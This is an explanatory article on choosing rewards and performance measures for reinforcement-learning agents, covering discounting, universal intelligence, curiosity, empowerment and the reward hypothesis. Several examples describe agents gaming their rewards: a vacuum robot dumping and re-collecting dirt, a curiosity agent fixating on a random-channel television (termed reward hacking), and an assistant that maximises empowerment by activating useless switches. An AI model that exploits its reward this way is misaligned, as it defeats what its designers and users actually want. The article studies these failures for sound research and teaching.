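# Choosing Rewards and Performance Measures for Reinforcement-Learning Agents

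## What are rewards and performance measures?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical signal. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games, control robots and hold conversations. The method needs no examples of correct behaviour, but a person has to decide what to reward, such as games won, metres walked or answers that readers liked. A program trained on a badly chosen reward can become very good at something nobody wanted.

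The field's vocabulary comes from the theory of Markov decision processes, a mathematical model of making one decision after another. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set it out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. The *agent* is the learner and decision-maker, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the *state*, and picks an action. One step later it receives a *reward*, a single number, and enters a new state. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, from start to end. The agent's *policy* is its rule, which may involve chance, for choosing an action in each state. *Task* here means what the designer wants done in a given environment, before anyone has expressed it as a number.

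Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors and sensors as part of its environment, so the boundary between agent and environment can lie inside the machine. They also place the computation of the reward in the environment, even when it runs on the same hardware as the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may know exactly how the reward is computed and still find the task difficult, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

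A reward is always a single number, even when it reflects several criteria. For a robot arm that picks up and places objects, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for each object placed, with a small deduction at every step for jerky movement. In his handbook article *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto mentions a weighted sum as one way to combine such criteria. Whoever chooses the weights decides how much smoothness is worth one more object.

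### From rewards to a return

An agent that grabbed the largest reward on offer at each step would often do badly, because an action also affects which rewards it can reach later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward on the first step, R₂ the reward on the second, and so on. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Because both the environment and the policy can involve chance, the same policy may produce a different return on each run. The agent therefore seeks the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability.

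Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives two reasons for using a discount factor, γ. First, it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no end. An agent that receives a reward of 1 on every step forever has an infinite undiscounted return, but at γ = 0.9 its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Second, it favours earlier rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen. Murphy also interprets γ as an assumption about the run's length, with a probability of 1 − γ that the next step is the last. Only the immediate reward counts at γ = 0, and γ = 1 means no discounting, which is safe when every run is sure to end.

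### A goal three steps away

Take a corridor in which the goal lies three squares to the right of the agent. Each step moves the agent one square left or right, and reaching the goal ends the run. The designer pays 1 on arrival and 0 on every other step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Walking straight there brings rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so the return is

0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.

An agent that wastes two steps arrives on the fifth and gets 0.9⁴, about 0.66. One that never arrives gets 0.

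The straight walk earns a higher return than the slower one only because of discounting. With γ = 1, the return is exactly 1 whether the agent arrives on the third step or the three-hundredth. Sutton and Barto pose a puzzle in which a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, adds up the rewards without discounting, and then finds that the robot is not getting better at escaping. They ask whether the designer has really communicated the goal. If the robot eventually escapes on every run, it already gets the highest possible return, and escaping faster would not increase it. Murphy therefore treats the discount factor as a design choice, like the reward.

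The designer could instead remove the reward for arriving and give −1 for every step. The straight walk then returns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, the five-step walk about −4.10, and wandering forever −10. Going straight to the goal is still best, and the shorter walk now scores higher even without discounting (−3 versus −5). This reward is a common choice for mazes. But it gives the highest score to whichever run ends soonest, so it matches the aim of reaching the goal only if a run can't end any other way.

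Suppose there is also an open shaft one square to the agent's left, and falling into it also ends the run. Under the original reward, the agent earns 0 by falling into the shaft and 0.81 by reaching the goal. Under the per-step penalty, it earns −1 by falling into the shaft and −2.71 by reaching the goal, so the best policy is to step into the shaft.

Even adding a constant to every reward can do this kind of damage when runs can end, because longer runs collect the constant more often. With 1 added to every reward in the first version of the corridor, the straight walk returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52, while pacing up and down forever returns 10. In a task that never ends, a constant c raises the return from every state by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies doesn't change, as readers prove in another of Sutton and Barto's exercises.

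### Four numbers that people confuse

An engineer training an agent in that corridor deals with several numbers that all seem to indicate how well things are going. Each serves a different purpose, and any one can look good while another looks terrible.

The *performance measure* is the rule by which the designer judges the finished agent, based on everything that happened. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) have outside observers set the standard of success and apply it. The measure need not appear in the agent's program. For example, a pocket calculator's square-root function can be judged perfectly accurate although its code contains no measure of accuracy. Russell and Norvig also consider when to judge the agent important, because a score taken after the first hour favours agents that start fast and then idle. For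 the corridor, a sensible measure might be the share of a hundred test runs that end at the goal within ten steps.

The *training reward* is what the agent receives at each step while it learns. The designer may derive it from the performance measure or choose something else. In the corridor with the shaft, an agent trained on the per-step penalty achieves the best available return but scores zero on the test just described. Designers can still have decent reasons for letting the two differ. A score given only at the end of a long run provides little for an agent to learn from early in training, so some designers add intermediate rewards, known as shaping rewards.

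The *loss* is the number that a learning algorithm pushes down as it adjusts the program's internal parameters. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the loss usually reflects the quality the designer cares about, and a falling loss is good news. OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization*, a tutorial with working code, explains why that habit misleads in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The simplest of these algorithms works as follows:

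1. It runs the current policy and records a batch of trajectories.
2. For each action taken, it multiplies the logarithm of the action's probability by the return of the run.
3. It averages these products and reverses the sign. The result is the loss.
4. It changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then collects a new batch.

For that one update, lowering the loss moves the policy towards a higher expected return. After the update this no longer holds, because the batch came from the old policy. If every run in the batch returned −3, for example, an algorithm that kept training on that batch could send the loss towards minus infinity just by making the recorded actions less and less likely, whatever the policy did instead. OpenAI tells readers that "the loss function means nothing" and that they should watch only the average return.

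Finally there is the *value estimate*, the agent's own prediction of the return it can expect from where it stands. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook's *Introduction*, call rewards primary and values secondary. The environment hands out rewards directly, whereas the agent has to estimate values from experience and keep revising them. Yet in most of the methods they cover it is the values that guide the choice of action. For an agent that walks straight down the corridor, with 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the correct values are 0.81 at the start, 0.9 one square further on and 1 on the square beside the goal. Barto describes a common way of learning them, which compares two successive predictions after each step:

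error = reward + γ × (estimate for the new state) − (estimate for the old state)

The algorithm then adjusts the old estimate slightly to shrink the error. If the agent had estimated the start's value at 0.5, its first step would give an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31, and the estimate would go up. A small error shows that the agent predicts its return well, but the return itself may still be low. For example, an agent that paces back and forth forever without earning any reward always has an error of 0 if it predicts a return of 0.

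### Mitchell's definition of learning

In his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defines learning in terms of a performance measure. A program learns from experience E, relative to a class of tasks T and a measure P, if its "performance at tasks in T, as measured by P ..." (quoted in the University of Auckland's *COMPSCI 367 Tutorial 3*). Under this definition, nobody can determine whether a program has learned until P is specified. The definition is broad enough to cover a database whose answers improve because users keep correcting the entries, as the University of Auckland's course notes point out.

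In Mitchell's usual example, given in the lecture slides for the textbook (1997), the task is to play checkers, the performance measure is the percentage of games won in the world tournament, and the experience is play against itself. The University of Washington's *Example*, a course slide on the same case, gives the measure as the percentage of games won "against opponents" and does not specify who they are. This difference could reverse the assessment of a program, because one that beats beginners nineteen times in twenty might not win a single tournament game.

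In the checkers case, the measure is also well separated from the experience. The program never plays a world champion in practice, and it meets only the positions that its own style of play leads to. Its practice results cannot replace the measure, because a program that plays an exact copy of itself, taking each side equally often, will win about half of the decided games however strong it becomes. To find out whether the training worked, somebody has to enter the program in a tournament or test it against similar opponents.

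### Who supplies the measure

In all of these cases, the measure comes from a person. Russell and Norvig consider asking the agent how satisfied it is with its own performance, but reject the idea because some agents could not answer and others would fool themselves, as people do when they decide they never wanted something they failed to get. A designer can have a second program do the scoring, but must still decide what that program should score.

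The performance measure is meant to capture the *true objective*, which is what the designer actually wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Sutton and Barto insist that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", but the learning algorithm does nothing to ensure that they do. The algorithm takes a reward, which ranks all possible policies by expected return, and searches for a policy near the top of that ranking. A better algorithm finds a higher-ranked policy, or finds it sooner, but doesn't change the ranking.

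The corridor with the shaft is an example, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. An untrained agent that moves left or right at random reaches the goal in a quarter of its runs and falls into the shaft in the rest. Its runs last three steps on average, so its expected return is −3, the same as walking straight to the goal. A competent learner soon discovers that going straight into the shaft returns −1, and from then on it never reaches the goal, so better optimisation reduces the success rate from a quarter to zero.

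The reward is easy to fix once somebody has seen the problem. Any arrival bonus greater than 2 makes the straight walk score highest again, since −3 plus the bonus then exceeds −1. But somebody has to know about the shaft and care whether the agent falls into it. In a footnote about a floor-cleaning agent, Russell and Norvig warn that "you often get what you ask for."

A trained agent can behave badly for two reasons, and the return on the training reward helps to distinguish them if the designer knows roughly what a high return would be. If the return is low, the agent is failing at the task the reward defines, and a better algorithm or more training may help. If the return is high and the behaviour is still bad, the fault is in the reward, and more training on it will only make the bad behaviour more consistent.

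## Why does no single measure serve every task?

Russell and Norvig write in the third edition of their textbook that "there is not one fixed performance measure for all tasks and agents". A designer normally devises one to suit the circumstances, which they warn is harder than it sounds, using a robot vacuum cleaner as their example.

An obvious measure for a cleaning robot is the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, but the robot can increase that amount by dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again. In the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig imagined an agent that brings in a fresh load of dirt every morning.

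A small version of the example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The floor holds three units of dirt, and the run lasts 20 steps. Picking up or dumping one unit takes one step, and moving takes no time. The first robot picks up the three units and stops. The second picks them up, then spends the remaining 17 steps dumping one unit and picking it up again. The third picks up all three units, dumps them all, and repeats this until the run ends.

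| Robot | Units collected | Steps ending with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans once and stops | 3 | 18 |
| Dumps and re-collects one unit at a time | 11 | 9 |
| Dumps and re-collects all three units | 11 | 3 |

Rewarding each unit of dirt collected ranks the honest cleaner last and gives the other two robots the same score, although one of them leaves the floor dirty for far longer. Rewarding each step with a clean floor ranks all three as a householder would.

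Russell and Norvig conclude from the example that designers should base the measure on what they want to be true of the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave. The householder wants a clean floor, so the measure should reward that rather than the act of picking up dirt. They propose one point for each clean square at each step, perhaps with deductions for electricity and noise. The rule can be hard to follow because, as they noted in the first edition, weighing the dirt is easier than finding out how clean the floor is.

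A measure that follows the rule can still give the same score to robots that suit different tasks. Suppose a measure awards one point for each clean square at each step, and two robots work on ten-square floors for 20 steps. One keeps five squares clean throughout, while the other keeps all ten clean for half of the run and none for the other half. Both score 100. A shop that opens for half the day would want the second robot if the floor was clean during opening hours, whereas a hotel lobby that must never look filthy needs the first. Russell and Norvig compare this to choosing between a humdrum life and one of highs and lows, and they leave the answer to the reader.

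### The argument against a universal measure

The vacuum cleaner shows that one particular measure was a bad choice. A more general argument concludes that no fixed measure can be right for every task:

1. An environment's dynamics, the rules that determine what follows from each action, do not say which outcomes are good.
2. Two tasks in the same environment can require opposite rankings of the same behaviour.
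3. A fixed measure gives each behaviour one score, whatever the task, so it must fail at least one of the two.
4. A measure that takes the task as an input avoids the conflict, but then somebody has to specify the task in that input.

An environment's dynamics don't determine what is good, though this is easy to overlook because the standard theory has the environment deliver the reward. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, gives the example of Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. The program that simulates the cart also computes the reward, but the reward for an upright pole was chosen by the exercise's designers and does not follow from the laws of motion. Mathewson allows that an evolutionary process might one day produce rewards without a designer, but expects that people would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour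 was good. Even Legg and Hutter (2007), who proposed a single measure for all agents in *Universal Intelligence*, concede that the universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents.

Two tasks can require opposite rankings of the same robots. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's manufacturer wants to find out how long the suction motor lasts. The floor, the dirt and the possible actions are the same as in the home, but now collecting 11 units is better than collecting 3. The householder needs a measure that ranks the robot that only cleans above the one that dumps dirt and re-collects it, and the manufacturer needs the reverse. A measure that ranks either robot higher fails one of these users, and a measure that ties the robots fails both. Similarly, the same board-game program may have to beat a grandmaster or give a child an enjoyable game.

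Even if one broad aim, such as human welfare, lies behind both tasks, using it to measure performance would still require knowing the task. To score a robot by its contribution to welfare, an evaluator would need to know whether the robot was cleaning a home or testing a motor, and what the people involved wanted from it.

The argument allows for measures that cover many tasks. For example, counting the steps to the exit works for any maze in which the designer wants a quick escape. The argument also does not rest on the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern algorithms rather than measures. Those theorems take the score for each problem as given and show that all search algorithms do equally well on average over every possible problem.

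### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. Informally, they take intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

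Every environment in the formula's sum includes a goal. Legg and Hutter define an environment as a rule that produces the next observation and the next reward, and they acknowledge that this makes the goal implicit in the environment. The home and the motor test would be two environments in the sum, with the same floor but different rewards. The formula adds up an agent's results in both, so a householder choosing which robot to buy still has to pick out the relevant environment.

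The agent with the higher total can even be the worse choice for a specific task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, but Deep Blue is still the better choice for winning at chess.

The best defence of the formula is that it was meant to measure competence, not to specify what an agent should do. The score is useful because an agent with a very high one would do well in most simple environments and many complex ones, whatever their rewards. But someone still has to choose the weights, because K depends on a reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter pointed out that switching machines changes K by no more than a constant,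 and expected that constant to be small for reasonable machines.

Hutter later helped show how much the choice of reference machine can matter. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) described an environment in which the agent's first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores above 0.999 out of 1 if its first action is the right one and below 0.001 otherwise. With similar constructions, they brought any computable policy, including doing nothing, as close as they liked to the top score. They called the measure "entirely subjective". They acknowledged that their reference machines are contrived, but they knew of no principled way to identify a natural one. The weights are also uneven. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments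 with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that.

### Curiosity

Other researchers have tried replacing outside goals with rewards based on the agent's own experience. In the simplest form of curiosity, the agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and its reward at each step is the size of the model's error.

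In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. They withheld the game score and the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal what the game rewards. One version of the agent still scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, each hit leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks, and running out of lives brings back the familiar full wall. The agent therefore learned to stay alive and hit bricks, which also earned points.

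These results are the best case for curiosity as a general measure, but they may depend on how games are designed. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and score may agree because designers arrange games so that progress brings new things to see. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity and score were barely related or the agent explored poorly, and the agent could do worse than random play.

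An agent can earn a curiosity reward from random noise without making progress on its task. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 at the goal. Agents trained only on that reward never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still came to reach the goal consistently in very long runs. A model cannot learn to predict a random picture, so its prediction error stays high, and so does the curiosity reward for changing the channel. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes this as reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly in a way the designer did not intend. An earlier remedy was to predict only those features of the scene that the agent can influence, but *How to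 Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails when the agent controls the television.

A stronger defence of curiosity, described in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), rewards the agent for learning progress, the rate at which its model's error falls, instead of for surprise. Suppose the error on the television stays at 5, while the error on a new room falls from 5 to 3 and then to 1. A reward equal to the error gives the agent 5 at every step in front of the television. If the reward is the fall in error, the agent gets nothing at the television and 2 for each improvement in the room.

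A fall in error measured on one observation, however, is an unreliable guide. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) therefore trained a second network to estimate how much error would remain after training, and rewarded only the error above that level. They tested the method in a small grid world with both predictable and random parts. Their agent learned faster and built a more accurate model than agents rewarded for raw error or for visiting unfamiliar places.

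This reward is a good measure of progress if the task is to build an accurate model, but it would not train a robot to keep a floor clean. Once the robot can predict what happens when it picks up or dumps dirt, it earns no more reward for doing either, and its reward is the same whether the floor is clean or dirty.

### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open today. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to argue that being prepared has a value of its own, whatever the task turns out to be. Empowerment expresses an agent's preparedness as a number of bits:

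empowerment = max I(A; S)

A stands for the agent's actions and S for what its sensors register afterwards. I is the mutual information between them, which is how much can be learned about one from the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. In the middle of a room, a robot that can step in four directions or stay where it is has an empowerment of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a dead end it can only stay or leave, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

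Salge and colleagues present empowerment as independent of any task, with the same formula for any body in any surroundings. An agent that can no longer affect anything it perceives scores 0. Noise on a screen adds nothing to the score if the agent can't influence it, so empowerment avoids the simplest form of the trap of rewarding curiosity. But they concede that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a desired state that offers it few options. If a householder wants the vacuum cleaner shut in a cupboard while guests are visiting, the right behaviour lowers its empowerment.

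Empowerment can also fail as a measure when an assistant applies it to the person it is supposed to help. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. A robot can activate either a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals or the controls that lead to them. With the board, the person can flip any one switch or none at each step, which makes eight options, so three steps give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The useful controls allow 13 distinguishable trajectories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore activates the board, and the person can't reach any goal, although the other controls would have made all four reachable.

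Empowerment does better in environments without such useless options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was somebody's possible goal. Empowerment tended to rank these situations similarly to a quantity that rises with people's ability to attain their goals, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. Even under these favourable conditions, empowerment is at best a rough guide to that ability.

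A designer could repair the switch example by counting only the parts of the environment that matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows for this by including in its definition a "sensor" that selects what the agent seeks to control. If the sensor left out the switches, the board would score 0 bits. But the designer needs to know something about the person's goals to know which parts to leave out.

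### Goal-conditioned rewards

A goal-conditioned reward takes the goal as an input. In a simple version, the designer supplies a set of states that count as success, and the agent receives 1 for reaching any of them and 0 otherwise. The policy also takes the goal as an input, so it can choose different actions in the same state for different goals. One formula and one trained agent can then serve many tasks, such as fetching a cup or fetching a plate, without new reward code for each. Developers of language models do something similar when they write a separate marking scheme for each prompt.

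This is the most practical of the candidates, and it accepts the last step of the argument. Somebody still has to state the goal in a form that the reward can use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give "never enter the room" as an example of a goal that a set of ordinary states cannot express, because it concerns the whole path. The designer first has to add what happened earlier to the description of each state. A reward of 1 for success also doesn't account for noise, electricity or anything else that the goal leaves out.

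Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that no measure can guarantee success if it ignores which goal belongs to which result. In their example, a person pursues one of two goals through a system that delivers the intended result 90% of the time and otherwise fails. If the connections are swapped, so that pursuing either goal produces the result meant for the other, an observer still learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal from what happens, but the person's success rate drops from 90% to zero. Any statistic that stays the same when the goals are swapped gives both systems the same score.

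### One task and several people

A specified task may still allow more than one measure, because the same behaviour can affect people differently. Suppose somebody in the vacuum cleaner's home works nights and sleeps through the first ten of the 20 steps. If the robot cleans at once, the floor is clean for 18 steps and the sleeper hears three steps of noise. If it waits until step 11, the floor is clean for only 8 steps and the sleeper hears nothing. Each choice is better for a different member of the household. Deducting points for each step of noise the sleeper hears produces a single ranking, but the ranking depends on the size of the deduction. Cleaning at once wins by 9 to 8 if the deduction is 3 points per step, but loses by 6 to 8 if it is 4.

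Russell and Norvig's automated taxi affects people who want different things. Passengers want a fast and comfortable trip, the owner wants profit, and other drivers want as little disturbance as possible. Mathewson asks who designs a reward and who is affected by the behaviour it produces, especially when these are different people. Asking everyone involved may not settle which measure to use, because people disagree with each other and sometimes change their own minds from one day to the next.

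A measure that covers only the user can hide harm to somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations in which an assistant helps one user while a bystander moves around the same grid. Assistants sometimes left the bystander with less control, including assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, a measure that did not include the bystander's own interests. Giving these assistants the power to freeze the bystander reduced the rate of disempowerment to 27%. The researchers attribute this to how the assistant calculated the user's empowerment. The calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant had no incentive to freeze anyone.

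Adding the bystander's empowerment to the score would require a rule for combining it with the user's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes that the standard definition does not provide one. A designer who reports the user's and the bystander's results separately can at least see when one gains and the other loses.

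## Can every goal be written as one number to maximise?

Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004. It states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives, where each reward is a single number. Sutton and Barto repeat the claim in their textbook. The hypothesis allows each task to have its own reward, so the argument against a universal measure does not refute it. It would be false only if some task had no suitable reward.

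*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains why the hypothesis matters by pairing it with John McCarthy's remark that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both claims are right, a complete solution to reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

Proving or refuting the hypothesis requires a definition of a goal. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent observed and did. The ranking also covers gambles, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another, because an agent can rarely be sure which history its policy will produce. A reward expresses the goal if expected return ranks policies in the same order as the goal does. Bowling and colleagues used these definitions to work out exactly which goals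 a reward can express.

### Five conditions on a goal

Four of their conditions come from expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Fruit and chocolate are enough to illustrate them:

1. *Completeness*: for any two outcomes, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Liking an apple and a banana equally is allowed, but having no view is not.
2. *Transitivity*: a person who prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, also prefers an apple to chocolate.
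3. *Independence*: a person who prefers an apple to a banana keeps that preference when each is only a possible prize. A coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails is then better than an identical coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
4. *Continuity*: if the person ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, some weighting of the apple-or-chocolate coin makes tossing it exactly as good as a sure banana.

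Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its *utility*, so that the preferred gamble always has the higher average utility. We can find these numbers with the break-even coin. If the apple is worth 1 and the chocolate 0, and a 70% chance of the apple with a 30% chance of the chocolate is as good as a sure banana, then the banana is worth 0.7.

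These four conditions are enough to define a reward. After each step, the agent receives the change in the utility of its history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. But each reward can depend on everything that has happened since the start, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Standard algorithms need a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step.

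For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose a fair coin decides whether somebody gets an apple or a banana, and one of the fruits comes with an hour's wait. With a discount factor of 1, the person must not mind which fruit has the wait attached. With a discount factor of 0.9, the person would rather wait for the banana, because waiting shrinks the apple's advantage from 0.3 to 0.27. In general, putting the same step in front of two possible futures may weaken the preference between them by a fixed factor, but may not reverse it. The utility of a history then has a simple form:

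utility of (step, then the rest) = reward for the step + γ × utility of the rest

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions. They also provided a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In their theorem, the goal determines γ, which may vary from step to step. In practice, designers also choose γ to make learning easier.

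Psychologists have shown many times that people's choices break the axioms of expected-utility theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people behave while pursuing a goal is separate from the goal itself. This answer accounts for mistakes, but some goals break a condition even when the person holding them has made none.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier started from tasks and asked which of them a Markov reward could convey. They considered three ways in which a designer might define a task:

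- A set of acceptable policies divides all the agent's possible policies into good and bad.
- An ordering of policies can have more levels. On a grid with a goal and a fire, for example, it can rank walking into the fire below standing still forever, although neither reaches the goal.
- An ordering of trajectories ranks individual runs, so it can include details such as reaching the goal within thirty steps.

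For each of these, Abel and colleagues found a task that no Markov reward expresses. To see why, suppose a warehouse robot drives back and forth between a north aisle and a south aisle, and can keep left or right in each. The designer wants it to use the same side in both aisles, so that workers know where to expect it, but doesn't mind which side. Two of the four possible policies are therefore acceptable.

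Let N_L and N_R be the rewards for keeping left and right in the north aisle, and S_L and S_R the rewards in the south aisle. The robot starts in the north and repeats the same two rewards forever, so each policy's return is one of these sums multiplied by 1/(1 − γ²):

- left in both aisles: N_L + γS_L
- right in both aisles: N_R + γS_R
- left in the north, right in the south: N_L + γS_R
- right in the north, left in the south: N_R + γS_L

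The scores of the two same-side policies add up to N_L + N_R + γ(S_L + S_R), and so do the scores of the two side-switching policies. The same-side policies therefore can't both score higher than both side-switching policies, because their total would then be larger. If the designer makes both same-side policies optimal, the side-switching policies become optimal too.

The same difficulty arises outside warehouses. When two policies are optimal from every state, each always picks an action that leads to the best return still available. An agent that follows one policy in some states and the other elsewhere does the same, so this mixture is optimal too. Abel and colleagues' example is the reverse of the warehouse task, since their agent must take a different action in each of two states. They also mention an agent on a grid that may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

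Tasks with no suitable reward are not rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### What memory changes

The warehouse task becomes easy to express as a reward once the state records which side the robot used last. The designer gives a reward of 1 when the robot keeps to the same side as in the previous aisle, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, always keeping left or always keeping right gives a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while switching sides in every aisle gives 0. A mixture of the two good policies no longer has to be good, because after the first aisle a robot that has kept left is never in the same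 state as one that has kept right.

The original task broke the fifth condition. Keeping left in the south aisle is better than keeping right if the robot kept left in the north aisle, but worse if it kept right there, so changing the shared earlier step reverses the preference. This happened because the robot's state didn't record which side it had kept to in the north aisle, not because of the number of rewards.

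An agent that remembers everything can face 1,048,576 different histories after twenty left-or-right choices. If it treats each one as a new state, it has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore try to store only what the task needs. One way is to use a *reward machine*, a small set of internal states that change when certain events occur and determine which reward applies. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives an example in which an agent mines metal and takes it to a market, where it earns 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. The machine's state records which metal the agent collected, so standard learning algorithms can handle the task. Ordinary reward machines give fixed rewards and cannot represent a price that fluctuates at random, so the paper introduces a version that can.

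### One number or several?

A year before the theorem, Sutton and three colleagues made the bolder claim, in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021), that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. They argued that even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected might be enough to produce intelligence, because a very good collector would have to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They recognised that agents often have several concerns, but held that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

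Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. One of their arguments is that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose one delivery policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and a third scores 4 for each. If speed has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, their weighted sums are 10w, 10 − 10w and 4. At least one of the first two sums is always 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the third policy, even though a customer who wants every parcel to arrive fairly soon and fairly intact would prefer it.

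That argument applies to weighted sums, but not to all single-number rewards. The designer could give the agent one reward at the end of the run, equal to the lower of the two scores. The balanced policy would then receive 4 and the others 0. The agent's state would have to include both running totals, which again requires more memory.

Limits on averages are harder to write as one number. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot wants it to deliver as many parcels as possible, with no more than one breakage a day on average.

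| Plan | Parcels per day | Breakages per day |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 20 | 2 |
| Drive carefully | 10 | 0 |
| Drive fast on half the days, stay in the depot otherwise | 10 | 1 |
| Drive carefully on half the days, stay in the depot otherwise | 5 | 0 |

Driving carefully is better than driving fast, which exceeds the breakage limit. But if the robot spends half its days in the depot, driving fast on the other days stays within the limit and delivers twice as much as driving carefully. The same change to both plans has reversed the preference, so the goal violates independence. No reward can reproduce this reversal, because adding the same depot days to both plans never changes which has the higher expected return. The owner's best plan is to drive fast on half the days and carefully on the rest, for 15 parcels and one breakage. Under any reward, the expected return of that mixture is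 halfway between those of its two parts, so it can't be higher than both.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that such objectives don't always fit their definition of a goal. This defends the hypothesis only if their axioms describe every sensible goal. An owner with a fixed repair budget has an ordinary reason to limit average breakages, so the definition seems to exclude some goals that people have.

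*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that living things have goals of this kind. An organism needs to keep its temperature and acidity within lethal limits, not maximise them. But a single reward can represent death from overheating by ending the run and all further reward. The argument therefore works only if the limit is on an average or a probability, as in the paper's example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget.

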